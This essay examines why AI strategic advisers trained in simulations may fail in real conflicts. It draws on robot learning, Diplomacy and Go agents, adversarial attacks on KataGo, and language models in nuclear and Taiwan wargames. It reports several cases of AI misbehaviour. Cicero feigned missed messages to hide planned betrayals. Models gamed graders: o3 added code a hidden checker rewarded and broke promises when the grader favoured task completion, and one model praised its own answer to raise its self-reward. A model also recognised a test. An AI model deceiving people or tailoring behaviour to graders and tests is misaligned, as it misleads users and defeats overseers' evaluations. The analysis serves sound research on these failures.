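Some robots learn directly from real attempts, without a person turning each fault into a rule. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, trained robot arms on tasks such as inserting a memory card into a computer's circuit board. Training started from a small number of human demonstrations instead of a simulator. The arm then practised by trial and error, and a person briefly took over when it was about to make a mistake. A program judged from camera images whether each attempt had succeeded, and that judgement was the reward.

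Most tasks took 1 to 2.5 hours of real-world training, after which the arms succeeded almost every time. On average, the policies succeeded about twice as often as ones trained only to imitate people.

The method depends on quick, low-risk repetition. An arm that makes one attempt every 15 seconds makes 240 an hour. Each attempt starts from nearly the same position, the result is known within seconds, and a failure rarely does lasting damage. If a gentle push fails, the arm can try a harder one on the same part a moment later.

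Governments and armed forces make few strategic decisions, and each starts from a different situation. The results may take years to appear, by which time the economy, allies and leaders have also changed. A government also sees the result of only the option it chose. If it blockades a port and the enemy agrees to negotiate, nobody can know whether the enemy would have negotiated anyway.

### How many decisions a comparison needs

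Suppose an armed force wants to know whether a new adviser's plans succeed more often than the old one's. For each decision, it tosses a coin to choose which adviser to follow, then records success or failure. The number of decisions it needs for each adviser is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two true success rates. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5 per cent, meaning that two equally good advisers would appear to differ only one time in twenty. The 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference if it is real. For success rates of 60 and 50 per cent, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.49 / 0.01, or about 385.

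| New adviser's success rate, against 50% for the old one | Decisions needed for each adviser |
|---|---|
| 55% | about 1,560 |
| 60% | about 385 |
| 70% | about 91 |
| 80% | about 36 |
| 90% | about 17 |

The robot arm could make 385 attempts in about an hour and a half. A government that made ten comparable strategic decisions a year would need 77 years to collect 385 for each of two advisers, and few governments would choose at random which adviser's war plan to use.

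Without the coin, the comparison can be misleading however many decisions it includes. Suppose easy operations succeed 70 per cent of the time and hard ones 30 per cent, whether or not commanders follow the AI's plan. If commanders follow the plan in 80 easy cases and 20 hard ones, and reject it in 20 easy cases and 80 hard ones, the operations that followed it succeed 62 per cent of the time and the others 38 per cent. The advice looks very valuable even though it made no difference. Analysts can correct for this if they know which cases were hard, but they often have to judge that after seeing the result.

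The figure of 385 applies to comparisons based only on success or failure. The X-62A pilots did not need hundreds of flights to notice that the AI approached too fast, because they could see the approach. Likewise, one failed river crossing is enough to show that engineers need six hours to build a bridge when the plan allows two. Strategic feedback is most useful when people can see why something went wrong, and least useful when several explanations fit, as when an enemy unexpectedly refuses to surrender.

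### Live exercises

An exercise with real units is the closest equivalent of a test flight. A brigade can carry out the AI's plan against an opposing force that is trying to win, and the troops will find out whether orders arrive in time, the fuel lasts and the roads can carry the traffic. Officers can then suggest rules similar to the closure limit, such as a minimum rest period between attacks. Engineers can add these rules to the wargame and retrain the AI or select plans again.

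There are too few exercises to compare advisers by wins. At ten brigade exercises a year, the 770 needed would again take 77 years. Measurements such as delay or fuel used provide more information than a win or a loss, so comparisons based on them need fewer exercises. Giving several battalions the same mission on the same ground would also remove some of the differences between cases.

The enemy remains the least realistic part of an exercise. An opposing force from the same country knows the organizers' rules, returns home when the exercise ends and never has to decide whether to surrender its capital. Organizers may also intervene to protect other purposes of the exercise, such as training. In Millennium Challenge, a large US exercise in 2002 that combined live units with simulation, the opposing commander sank much of the American fleet early on. The organizers restored the ships and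 restricted what the opposing force could do, because thousands of people were waiting to train. But a system tuned on the final result would have learned that the fleet was safe.

### Smaller decisions that can be reversed

An armed force also makes thousands of minor decisions that it can change the next day, such as where to send a patrol aircraft or which depot should hold spare engines, and for these a coin toss is acceptable. If a navy tossed a coin each day at each of ten bases to choose between two advisers' patrol schedules, it would have 770 results after 77 days. The results would not be fully independent, because the weather or one busy smuggler could affect several bases at once, so it would be wise to run the trial for longer.

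These trials can improve advice about patrols, but they provide much less evidence about wars. RAND's Baltic wargames overrated Russia partly because their designers assumed it could repeat small operations on a large scale. An air force would make a similar mistake if it trusted an adviser with an invasion because its patrol schedules worked. The decisions that a staff can safely reverse are also those where an error matters least. Tuning on these decisions may teach an adviser to prefer quick results, since the data will not include a benefit that appears after two years.

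Some decisions only look reversible. A government can order a warship back to port, but the opponent will remember that the ship sailed towards its coast. If the opponent mobilizes in response, the next trial will take place under different conditions.

### Forecasts that resolve

Forecasts are easier to test than plans, and large tests of AI forecasters already exist. Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026) continually tests how well AI systems predict events in areas such as science, health and geopolitics. Developers enter forecasting bots, and selected professional forecasters answer some of the same questions.

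The best bots now forecast about as well as the professionals. Wilson (December 2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared a team of ten professionals with a team of the ten best bots on questions from May to August 2026. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, down from 20 points in spring 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* draws a similar conclusion from a separate test against superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records.

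These results are good evidence that AI systems can judge what is likely to happen. An armed force could use such questions to reject a badly informed or overconfident adviser within months instead of decades. But an adviser has to do more than answer questions that somebody else has written. It has to think of the options, decide how much risk is acceptable and predict what each option would cause. Only the chosen option produces a result, so predictions about the rejected options cannot be checked.

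Even perfect forecasts can be bad advice. Suppose half of all crises are dangerous and half are mild. Sending an aircraft carrier cuts the chance of war by a quarter, from 40 to 30 per cent in dangerous crises and from 4 to 3 per cent in mild ones. The government sends a carrier to 90 per cent of the dangerous crises and 10 per cent of the mild ones.

A perfect forecaster who knows only whether the carrier has sailed will correctly put the chance of war at about 27 per cent in a crisis with a carrier and about 8 per cent in one without. The chance is higher with a carrier mainly because the carrier's presence indicates that the crisis was already dangerous. A minister who read these forecasts as advice would keep the carrier at home and make war more likely. To give good advice, the forecaster would have to estimate how sending the carrier changes the chance of war, and a record of accurate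 predictions does not show that it can.

Planners can make advice more like forecasting by requiring each plan to include dated predictions, such as how many ships the enemy will move within three days. Each decision then gives ten or twenty results to check instead of a single success or failure. The predictions are not independent, since one wrong belief about the enemy may make them all wrong, but checking them can show which belief was wrong in time to change the plan.

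Most predictions attached to a rejected plan remain untested. Rewarding an adviser for accurate predictions would also be risky, because the adviser could raise its score by choosing plans with predictable results. For example, it is easy to forecast an enemy's reply to an ultimatum that no government would accept.

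## Diplomacy agents: strategies tuned against simulated opponents

Unlike the friction a robot encounters, an enemy may study the adviser by collecting its past recommendations, buying a similar system and searching for moves that the system handles badly. Researchers have examined this problem in board games, where the rules are exact, so any failure outside training must come from the other players.

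### A game that requires allies

In Diplomacy, seven players each control a European power in the years before the First World War. Each starts with three or four units, and a player wins by controlling 18 of the map's 34 supply centres. Players write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. An attack on a defended province usually needs support from a second unit, which may belong to another player, so it is hard to win without allies. Promises are not binding. In the "no-press" version, players cannot talk and can signal their intentions only through their moves.

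If nobody reaches 18 centres, a common scoring system gives each player a score equal to the square of their centre count divided by the sum of everyone's squares. Three survivors with 17, 10 and 7 centres would score about 66, 23 and 11 per cent. Seven equally good players would each average one seventh, or 14.3 per cent.

In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent called DORA entirely by having it play against itself, with no records of human games. They first tried a two-player version, France against Austria. Top human players could practise against DORA as often as they liked before the games that counted, but DORA still averaged 78 per cent over 26 games, after a statistical correction for luck.

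In the seven-player game, the researchers put one agent among six copies of another. SearchBot, an earlier program, learned from human games and looks one turn ahead. The human-start agent began with networks trained on human games and improved through self-play, but kept drawing its candidate moves from the human-trained network.

| Single agent | Six opponents | Single agent's score |
|---|---|---|
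| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from another training run | 7.5% |
| DORA from another training run | DORA | 3.2% |
| Human-start agent | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Human-start agent | DORA | 3.2% |

DORA did well against an older program that learned from human games, scoring 22.8 per cent against six copies of it. But it scored less than an equal share against SearchBot, and even less against a second DORA that differed only in the random numbers used in training.

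### Why skill with one group need not carry over

Self-play searches for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. In a balanced two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy wins at least half the time on average against any opponent. If some strategy could hold it below half, the other player would gain by switching to that strategy, so the pair would not be an equilibrium.

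With seven players this guarantee disappears, because a player's result depends on whether others help. Suppose two allies can attack a neighbour in the north or the south, and the attack succeeds only if one moves and the other supports the same move. If both expect to attack in the north, neither gains by switching to the south alone, so the northern attack is stable, and the southern attack is stable for the same reason. With ten such choices there are 1,024 stable combinations, and two training runs are unlikely to settle on the same one. An agent that has learned one combination will keep supporting attacks that allies trained on another don't make.

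Real crises usually involve more than two governments, and both sides can lose a war. Suppose Blue and Red are copies of one system trained in a wargame, and both learn to treat a submarine withdrawal as an offer to talk. Crises in the game would end quickly, and Blue's adviser would learn to recommend withdrawals. A real enemy might see a withdrawal as weakness and attack. More games between the two copies would only strengthen the habit.

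### A penalty for departing from human play

The remedy came a year later from Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*. They first trained a network to imitate people, using about 46,000 games from the website webDiplomacy. They left out turns on which a player had missed the deadline, and used only moves by the better-rated half of players. The network gives each possible move a probability, written τ(a). The agents then trained by self-play, but each simulated player tried to maximize

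(expected score) − λ × Σ π(a) log[π(a)/τ(a)]

where π(a) is the probability that the player chooses move a. The sum is zero if the player behaves exactly like the imitation network, and it grows as the two diverge. The number λ sets the size of the penalty. After many rounds of calculation, the probability of each move becomes proportional to

τ(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ)

where Q(a) is the move's expected score. Suppose people choose move A 90 per cent of the time and move B 10 per cent, although B would raise the score by 5 percentage points. With λ at 0.1, the player chooses B about 15 per cent of the time, which is still close to human habit. With λ at 0.01, it chooses B about 94 per cent of the time.

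Real players differ in how closely they follow habit, so the program draws each simulated player's λ from a range of values. After the opening turn, it uses a very small λ to pick its own move. It therefore models the others as behaving roughly like people of varying skill, and chooses nearly the best reply.

The researchers tested two such agents, Diplodocus-High and Diplodocus-Low, in a 200-game tournament. The High version stayed closer to human play during training. Sixty-two people took part, with six people and one program in each game. They knew that one player was a program but not which one. For comparison, the tournament also included DORA and BRBot, which had learned the best reply to the imitation network itself.

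| Agent | Opponents in training | Average score | Rank among 43 regular participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Players held near human habits | 27% ± 4 | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | Players held more loosely near them | 26% ± 4 | 3 |
| BRBot | The imitation network | 23% ± 4 | 6 |
| DORA | Copies of itself | 13% ± 3 | 32 |

The ranks come from ratings that also account for the strength of the opposition. The ± figures are standard errors, which are large because each agent played only 50 games. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that the tournament does not prove Diplodocus is better than the best people, or even better than BRBot. The gap between Diplodocus and DORA is much less likely to be due to luck.

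In a larger test against a mixed group of programs, most modelled on human play, the Diplodocus agents scored 29 and 28 per cent and BRBot scored 18. One likely reason for BRBot's lower score is that the imitation network blunders more often than the people it copies, so an agent trained to beat it learns to rely on those blunders. This is a simulator exploit where the opponent is the faulty part of the simulator. A wargame whose Red player is a language model imitating a foreign general could have the same fault, and Blue's best plan in the game might depend on mistakes the real general would not make.

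Starting from human play was not enough. An agent that began with the imitation network and then trained without the penalty scored 15 per cent in the same test, and its moves became less like people's during training. The penalty worked because it applied throughout training. Developers who start with a language model trained on human history and then tune it on wargame scores should expect a similar drift unless something keeps the model close to human behaviour.

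### System identification for opponents

The imitation network replaces an assumption about opponents with measurements, as the motor network did for ANYmal's joints. Varying λ adds some randomization around the measured behaviour. The method worked in Diplomacy because the data were unusually good. Every game starts from the same position under the same rules, and the website records every order. The researchers could also check the agents' predictions of human moves on about 630 games held out of training.

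A model fitted this way describes how people play against other people, not how they would play against Diplodocus after studying it. The tournament hid the players' identities, partly to stop people from ganging up on the program, and this also kept them from learning its habits. Afterwards, three expert players reviewed games by each agent without knowing which agent had played them. One called Diplodocus-Low the strongest, but thought its reasons for changing alliances were predictable and "potentially exploitable."

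Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop Meta's later Diplomacy agent, Cicero, gave Dharna and colleagues a similar example. As Germany, Diplodocus often built fleets instead of armies and left its border with France weakly defended. Most French players did not attack because they thought a naval Germany was no threat. The opening worked very well, but it depended on a belief that French players could abandon once they had seen the results.

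Cicero plays the full game, in which players send each other messages. Its developers had trained it not to announce false plans, so it often stopped writing to a player it was about to betray. It would then apologize for having missed the player's message. Zijlstra says this worked surprisingly well, as long as Cicero did not use the excuse repeatedly on the same person. A wargame that starts each run with fresh opponents would make this trick look more effective than it is, because no opponent would remember excuses from earlier runs.

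### Opponents trained to find a weakness

In the two-player game, Bakhtin and colleagues also froze DORA and trained a second agent only to beat it. The second agent won 90.5 per cent of the time against DORA, which had beaten top human players.

The best-known case comes from Go, in which two players take turns placing stones to surround territory and capture enemy groups. KataGo was the strongest Go program available to the public and had learned by playing against itself. Because one player's gain in Go is the other's loss, ideal self-play would produce a strategy that nobody could beat reliably. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) showed in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that KataGo was far from that ideal.

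Their attacker played against a frozen copy of KataGo and could query the copy's response to any position, but could not see the network's weights. It first won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. The researchers blocked this with a rule about passing and trained a new attacker, which got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99 per cent for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before the capture.

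The attacker won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. It still won 72 per cent of 50 games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move. Training the attacker took about 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo. The attacker was otherwise a poor player, and human amateurs beat it.

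One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the trick from the game records and won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without a computer's help. People had practised against KataGo since 2019, and it had done well against ordinary opponents, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited the weakness before.

The case is useful for strategy because KataGo trained under the same rules as the games it later lost, and only the opponent was different. Making a wargame's physics perfect would therefore not prevent this kind of failure.

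### Attempts at defence

KataGo's developers changed its training so that a small share of games, 0.08 per cent at first, started from positions in which the attack was under way. The original attacker's success rate fell sharply, and it lost all 50 games against one newer version. After further training, the attacker won 47 per cent of games against that version when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move.

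Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence on later versions and tried two more. In one, an attacker and KataGo took turns improving for nine rounds. In the other, the researchers trained a Go program with a different type of neural network, in case the old type was the cause. New attackers beat all three:

| Defence | New attacker's win rate | Attacker's computing power as a share of the defence's |
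|---|---|---|
| Practice from attack positions | 92% | 8% |
| Nine rounds of attack and repair | 90% | 26% |
| Nine rounds, another attacker | 81% | under 5% |

The new type of network also lost to ring attacks. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is the likely remaining cause, because a program that plays only against equal opponents gains little from exploring strange positions.

The defences helped somewhat. After the nine rounds, KataGo beat all but the latest of the attackers it had faced. The attacker in the last row won 81 per cent of games when KataGo examined 512 positions per move but only 4 per cent when it examined 4,096, according to *Iterated adversarial training*, a page on the project's website. More thinking time and more practice make attacks harder to find. But success against known attacks is weak evidence of safety against the next one, so a staff that has repaired an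 adviser after every red-team exercise should not conclude that the adviser is safe.

An enemy would find some of this harder in war, since it cannot fight thousands of trial campaigns either. But the adviser is a program, so it is the one part of a war that an enemy could copy exactly. The enemy may not need to steal it if it is a commercial or open-weight model.

### Language models and human opponents

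Most recent work on language models in Diplomacy compares programs with other programs. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) built software that lets any language model play the full game without special training, and found that larger models did best. *DipLLM* (2025) tests a fine-tuned model in the no-press game against copies of other agents, including Cicero. The results in the 2021 table give reason to doubt that either ranking predicts success against people.

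In *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, Li, Ng and colleagues (2025) labelled messages from human games by tactic, such as discussing moves, building rapport or apologizing. Players who used these tactics more tended to gain more supply centres, although the correlations were modest, at 0.13 to 0.24. Language models used a different mix of tactics from people, and fine-tuning on human games brought their mix closer to the human one. This comparison measures only how closely the models resemble people, and a model that apologizes as often as a person may still do so at the wrong time.

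Language models also differ from people as opponents. In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026), people and models played against the same simple bots. Gemini 2.5 and GPT 5.1 learned to exploit the bots' patterns sooner than people did, though people eventually reached a similar win rate. A Blue plan with a regular pattern might therefore fail early against a language model playing Red and last longer against a human staff. A weaker model, GPT OSS 120B, got worse over time, so a wargame's results could depend on which model plays Red.

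*Alpha-Kitten*, a card-game study from November 2026, isolates the effect of training opponents by varying how often an agent played against fixed outside opponents instead of copies of itself. One setting produced the best results against four outsiders (a random player, a rule-based bot and two language models) but some of the weakest against other trained agents, a contrast that no single rating would have shown.

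The best evidence from tests against people still concerns Cicero, an agent from 2022. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) reports that Cicero beats the average human player, although players found other people more open and cooperative than Cicero. Cicero had learned from human games, so its wins are consistent with the Diplodocus result.

Gu, Wongkamjan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy*, turned Cicero into an adviser. In 12 games with 41 players, they randomly chose each turn whether a player received suggested moves, suggested messages, both or neither. Players did best with both and slightly worse than average with neither, while messages alone were associated with poorer results. Beginners accepted about a third of the suggested moves and did roughly as well as experienced players, who accepted only 6 per cent.

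The trial was small, and Cicero was among the opponents, so the adviser was partly predicting its own behaviour. The adviser also sometimes told players to attack those they wanted as allies. Gu and colleagues suspect that this advice served Cicero's objective more than the player's. A government that values an alliance for reasons outside the victory score could receive the same kind of advice.

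### Opponents that learn about the advice

A state leaves far less evidence of how it behaves than the players on a website do. Suppose a government has backed down in three of four comparable crises. The 95 per cent range for its true rate of backing down runs from about 19 to 99 per cent, even if all four crises were alike and the same leader would decide the next one. An imitation model fitted to such a record is mostly guesswork, and a penalty for departing from it would keep the adviser close to that guess. Doctrine, speeches and exercises can add detail, but what a state says or practises may differ from what it does under threat.

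A correct model of an opponent can become wrong once the opponent learns how the adviser uses it. In the two-port example, the enemy lands in the north nine times out of ten. Defending only the north is then worth 9, and splitting the defence is worth 6 wherever the enemy lands. If the enemy guesses the advice, it lands in the south and the northern defence is worth 0. If q is the probability that the enemy has guessed, the northern defence is worth 9 × (1 − q). This is more than 6 only if q is below one third, and the record of past landings contains no information about q.

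A staff can estimate the damage by giving a red team a frozen copy of the adviser and time to study it, as the Go researchers did. The staff would then report two scores for each plan, one against the enemy as modelled and one against an enemy that has prepared for the advice. The second score can reveal weaknesses but cannot rule them out, because a better-funded red team might find some that the first one missed.

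A strategy sometimes works better when the other side understands it. Dharna and colleagues describe agents that repeatedly played the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate than if they betray each other. Agents that trained independently always betrayed each other. Agents that considered how their moves would change the other's learning learned tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and retaliates only after a betrayal. Tit-for-tat works better once the other player has recognized it, and so does a credible promise to defend an ally. But a plan that relies on surprise loses value as the enemy learns about it, so an adviser that several governments can buy is a poor source of such plans.

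## Language models as advisers in crisis exercises

DORA and Diplodocus each learned one board game. A general-purpose language model can read an intelligence summary and draft a plan for a crisis that nobody has turned into a game, so such models are the most likely source of strategic advice. Researchers have used them in crisis exercises as players, opponents and umpires. None of these exercises had a real outcome to compare with its results, so the researchers could not measure the sim-to-real gap.

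### Models and experts in the Taiwan Strait

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. In the game, a US carrier group meets many small Chinese militia vessels near the Taiwan Strait. Each team advises the president over two moves. In the first, it recommends rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. In the second, the weapon has misfired and caused casualties among the militia, and the team plans a response. The two moves offer 21 possible actions in all.

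The models and the experts played separately. In each of 80 games, one model played a whole team by writing a discussion among six advisers and then listing their decisions. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 actions about as often as the experts did, GPT-4 matched them on 10, and GPT-4o, the newest, on 9. A match means only that the researchers found no statistically significant difference. With 48 human teams and 80 simulated ones, the rates for a common action could differ by about 18 percentage points and still count as a match.

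All three models were more inclined than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing to use the AI weapon for automated targeting. The researchers also tested the models with the president's priorities added to the briefing, which were, in order, to protect American lives, limit damage to the carrier group and avoid escalation. With this addition, GPT-3.5 fired on Chinese vessels more often, and the other two models chose to hold fire less often.

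Lamparth and colleagues write that the simulated discussions maintained a "farcical harmony". Describing the advisers as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to the decisions. A staff that asked one of these models to play twenty different generals would therefore have received much the same opinion from each.

The study measured how closely models resemble experts. The designers made sure no action in the game was best, so neither the models nor the experts could do well or badly. Resembling experts is also a modest standard, because experts forecast real conflicts poorly in Green's research.

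### Nuclear crises between models

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had newer models play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. They played 21 games, three of them between copies of the same model.

Both sides moved at the same time. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The 30 possible actions ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the program replaced an action with a more violent one to imitate an accident, and only the side that had the accident knew. Some scenarios had a deadline, and others were open-ended, lasting up to 40 turns.

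| Model | Open-ended games, won–lost | Deadline games, won–lost | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 | 86% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 | 79% |

The win–loss columns leave out games in which a model played a copy of itself. An armed force choosing an adviser by these results would pick Claude based on the open-ended games and GPT-5.2 based on the deadline games. The samples are small, but if deadlines had made no difference, there would have been only about a 3 per cent chance of all six of GPT-5.2's wins falling in the deadline games. Payne cautions that the deadline scenarios differed from the others in more than their time limits.

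GPT-5.2 also became far more violent under deadlines, using tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and in every deadline game. A staff that had tested it only in open-ended exercises would have wrongly judged it cautious, as its opponents did. In one 12-turn game, Claude held a commanding lead on turn 11 and interpreted GPT-5.2's restraint as weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won.

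A wargame with a known last turn has a structural flaw: a side that strikes on that turn never faces retaliation, whereas real crises continue after a deadline. Payne did not train the models on the results, but a developer who did would reward last-turn strikes, and the trained model could then recommend a strike when a real government sets an ultimatum.

No model chose any of the eight available concessions. The mildest action they took was a return to the starting position, which made up about 7 per cent of all choices. Payne suggests that training may make escalation easier to learn than surrender, or that the models treated every concession as ruinous to their reputation. The results also included only wins and losses, so a side that gave up territory to save its cities counted as losing.

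In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) object that such games produce data about language models and reveal little about human conflict. They call it a category error to treat wargaming as a search for the best strategy, because its purpose is to study how people judge and decide under pressure. They would rather use language models to write scenarios, help umpires and analyse the players' discussions afterwards.

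Panda and Reddie were not surprised that the models escalated. The classic books on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and few authors have written about how to accept defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on being believed. A model trained on this material would learn the threats but not the doubts that officials express in private. Panda and Reddie offer this as a plausible explanation and have not tested it.

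Their objection is sound for anyone who wants to predict what human leaders will do. It matters less to a government choosing an adviser, which needs to know how the model itself behaves. Escalation is not a fixed trait of language models, whatever caused it in Payne's games, because a model that played Russia in another exercise was too restrained.

### A language model as Russia

*Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) reports on a wargame that George Mason University's National Security Institute ran in November 2025. Fifteen NATO defence attachés and senior military representatives played the alliance, and ChatGPT 4.0, an older OpenAI model, played Russia. The crisis began when Russia anchored a drilling platform with a naval escort in Norway's economic zone near Svalbard. The game's five turns covered about 24 hours.

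The organizers' prompt gave each part of the Russian government a weight in the decision and included a penalty for escalation, based on the risk of NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval and instability at home. When Norway tried to board the platform, the model responded with armed coast guard vessels, a protest at the United Nations, a ban on Arctic oil exports, staged video footage and covert underwater operations. The response divided the NATO players between those who wanted to continue and those who feared losing the public argument.

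The attachés and a group of outside experts on Russia recognized the model's mixture of legal claims, pressure and deniable action as typically Russian. But they found the model more logical and measured than the Kremlin. It never made a direct nuclear threat or a disproportionate move, and some participants thought it increased the pressure step by step whatever NATO did. Wolfe attributes the caution partly to the escalation penalty and partly to its training on a broad range of text, which favours consensus.

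These judgements measure plausibility, and they come from a single game without a human Russian team for comparison. They are still useful for finding the model's weak points. If Blue's planners tuned their advice against this opponent, bold plans would score well because the simulated Russia never overreacts. Planners who tuned against Payne's models might learn that any opponent facing defeat will use nuclear weapons. The organizers' instructions probably explain part of the difference, and they can be changed with a few lines of text.

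### Tuning advice to an umpire

In the Army War College's game over Taiwan, the language model helped decide what happened. Each team handed in a plan at the end of every turn, usually 5 to 10 pages long. The model recommended an outcome and wrote a timeline of events, which covered six months for the first day of play. War Room calls the results "universally positive", but this was a judgement about teaching, and the article reports no test of whether the rulings were realistic. The government-provided system kept freezing, so the groups switched to commercial ones, including ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. As a result, different groups may have had rulings from different models.

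A language model used as an umpire is a learned simulator, like the imitation of Doom in which a controller learned to make fireballs fade. It predicts outcomes from patterns in text, and its input includes the plan's own description of what will happen. Unlike a combat table, which uses only quantities such as the number of tanks, the model also processes the plan's wording. If the plan includes the claim that the assault "will shatter the defenders' morale", the model may rule that it does.

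The students used language models to help write their plans, so one model sometimes judged prose that another had helped write. The risk was small here because nobody tuned the plans to win and the faculty decided the large battles. It would be greater in an automated system that generated a thousand plans and kept the one with the best ruling.

Suppose the plans' true merit varies with a standard deviation of 10 points, and their wording independently shifts the umpire's score with the same standard deviation. The best of 1,000 plans will score about 46 points above the average, and about 23 of those points will come from its wording. Scoring the winner again would expose a lucky result but not this error, because the same wording would sway the umpire again. Staff could check for the effect by submitting the same orders in several wordings, or have one officer rewrite every plan in the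 same plain style before the umpire sees it.

Language models have learned to influence model judges, though the clearest examples are small. In the ACES case described earlier, comments in one model's code misled the model that labelled it. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, trained a small language model using its own ratings of its answers, from 0 to 9, as the reward. Results varied widely across the 60 training runs, and in at least one the model learned to praise its own answer as complete, well structured and worth "a full Band 10/10". Zhong calls this a toy project, and the same network wrote and rated the answers, so the judge changed during training along with the model it was judging, unlike an outside umpire.

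Larger models also sometimes tailor their output to their graders. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a version of OpenAI's o3 model that added irrelevant code to its answer because a hidden grading program checked for it. The paper also cites early training versions of Claude Opus 4.8, which speculated about what a grader would probably check and adjusted their output to match. A system tuned on an umpire's verdicts would have the same incentive, although none of these cases involves a military plan.

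### Advisers that can recognize an exercise

A robot arm's policy may exploit a simulator, but it has no concept of one. A language model has learned from documents about wargames, tests and grading, so it can represent that it is in an exercise or that something is scoring its answer. It can then behave differently in an exercise than in a real crisis.

A more accurate wargame would not fix an adviser that plans better when a briefing looks like an exercise. Suppose its plans are worth 8 in that case and 4 when the briefing looks real. A wargame with perfect rules would score the adviser at 8. The sim-to-real gap would still be 4, and system identification could not reduce it because the rules contain no error to correct.

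Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, measured how far a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards, a related tendency that they call reward-seeking. This is hard to detect when the grader rewards what the developers want, because a model that aims to satisfy either one will then behave the same way. The researchers therefore set up tests in which the grader's rewards and the developers' wishes differed.

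Researchers took versions of o3 from different stages of a training run that was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained them further on invented documents. One copy's documents stated that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership values honesty, and the other's stated the reverse. Each copy then faced a programming task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

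| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended mostly on what it believed the grader wanted. Across 14 programming tests, its tendency to side with the grader over users or developers rose on average during training, though the strength of the trend varied between tests. The researchers also studied a version of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, that had been trained to cheat on tests. Beliefs about the grader shifted its behaviour by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the ordinary version.

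The researchers used invented documents because a model may treat a preference stated in the prompt as a trap. In one example, GPT-5.5 treated it as a trap and wrote the code that users would prefer because it had recognized a test. If a staff directly asked its adviser whether it would behave differently in a real war, the adviser could likewise suspect a test and choose its answer to suit.

Reading the model's written reasoning helps only partly. In tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, two versions of o3 mentioned the grader in 30 to 32 per cent of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 per cent.

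Reward-seeking does not follow from every kind of training. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This was a course project on one model, but it is a reason not to assume that every adviser tuned on wargames will become a reward-seeker.

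In a wargame, the umpire grades the advice. An adviser could learn what each umpire likes and recommend that, and it would score very well in exercises. A real crisis has no umpire, and Højmark and colleagues warn that a reward-seeker's behaviour becomes hard to predict without oversight, because the approval it was trying to win no longer exists.

### Whether varied exercises help

Liu and colleagues recommend domain randomization for language-model agents, and the robot hand's success supports the idea. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Apollo Research with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, gives a reason for caution. It sets out a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning, and predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing, favours strategies that work across many environments, such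 as seeking reward.

An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, led to the same hypothesis. In it, reward-seeking can be very rare at the start of training and still dominate by the end if the training is varied enough.

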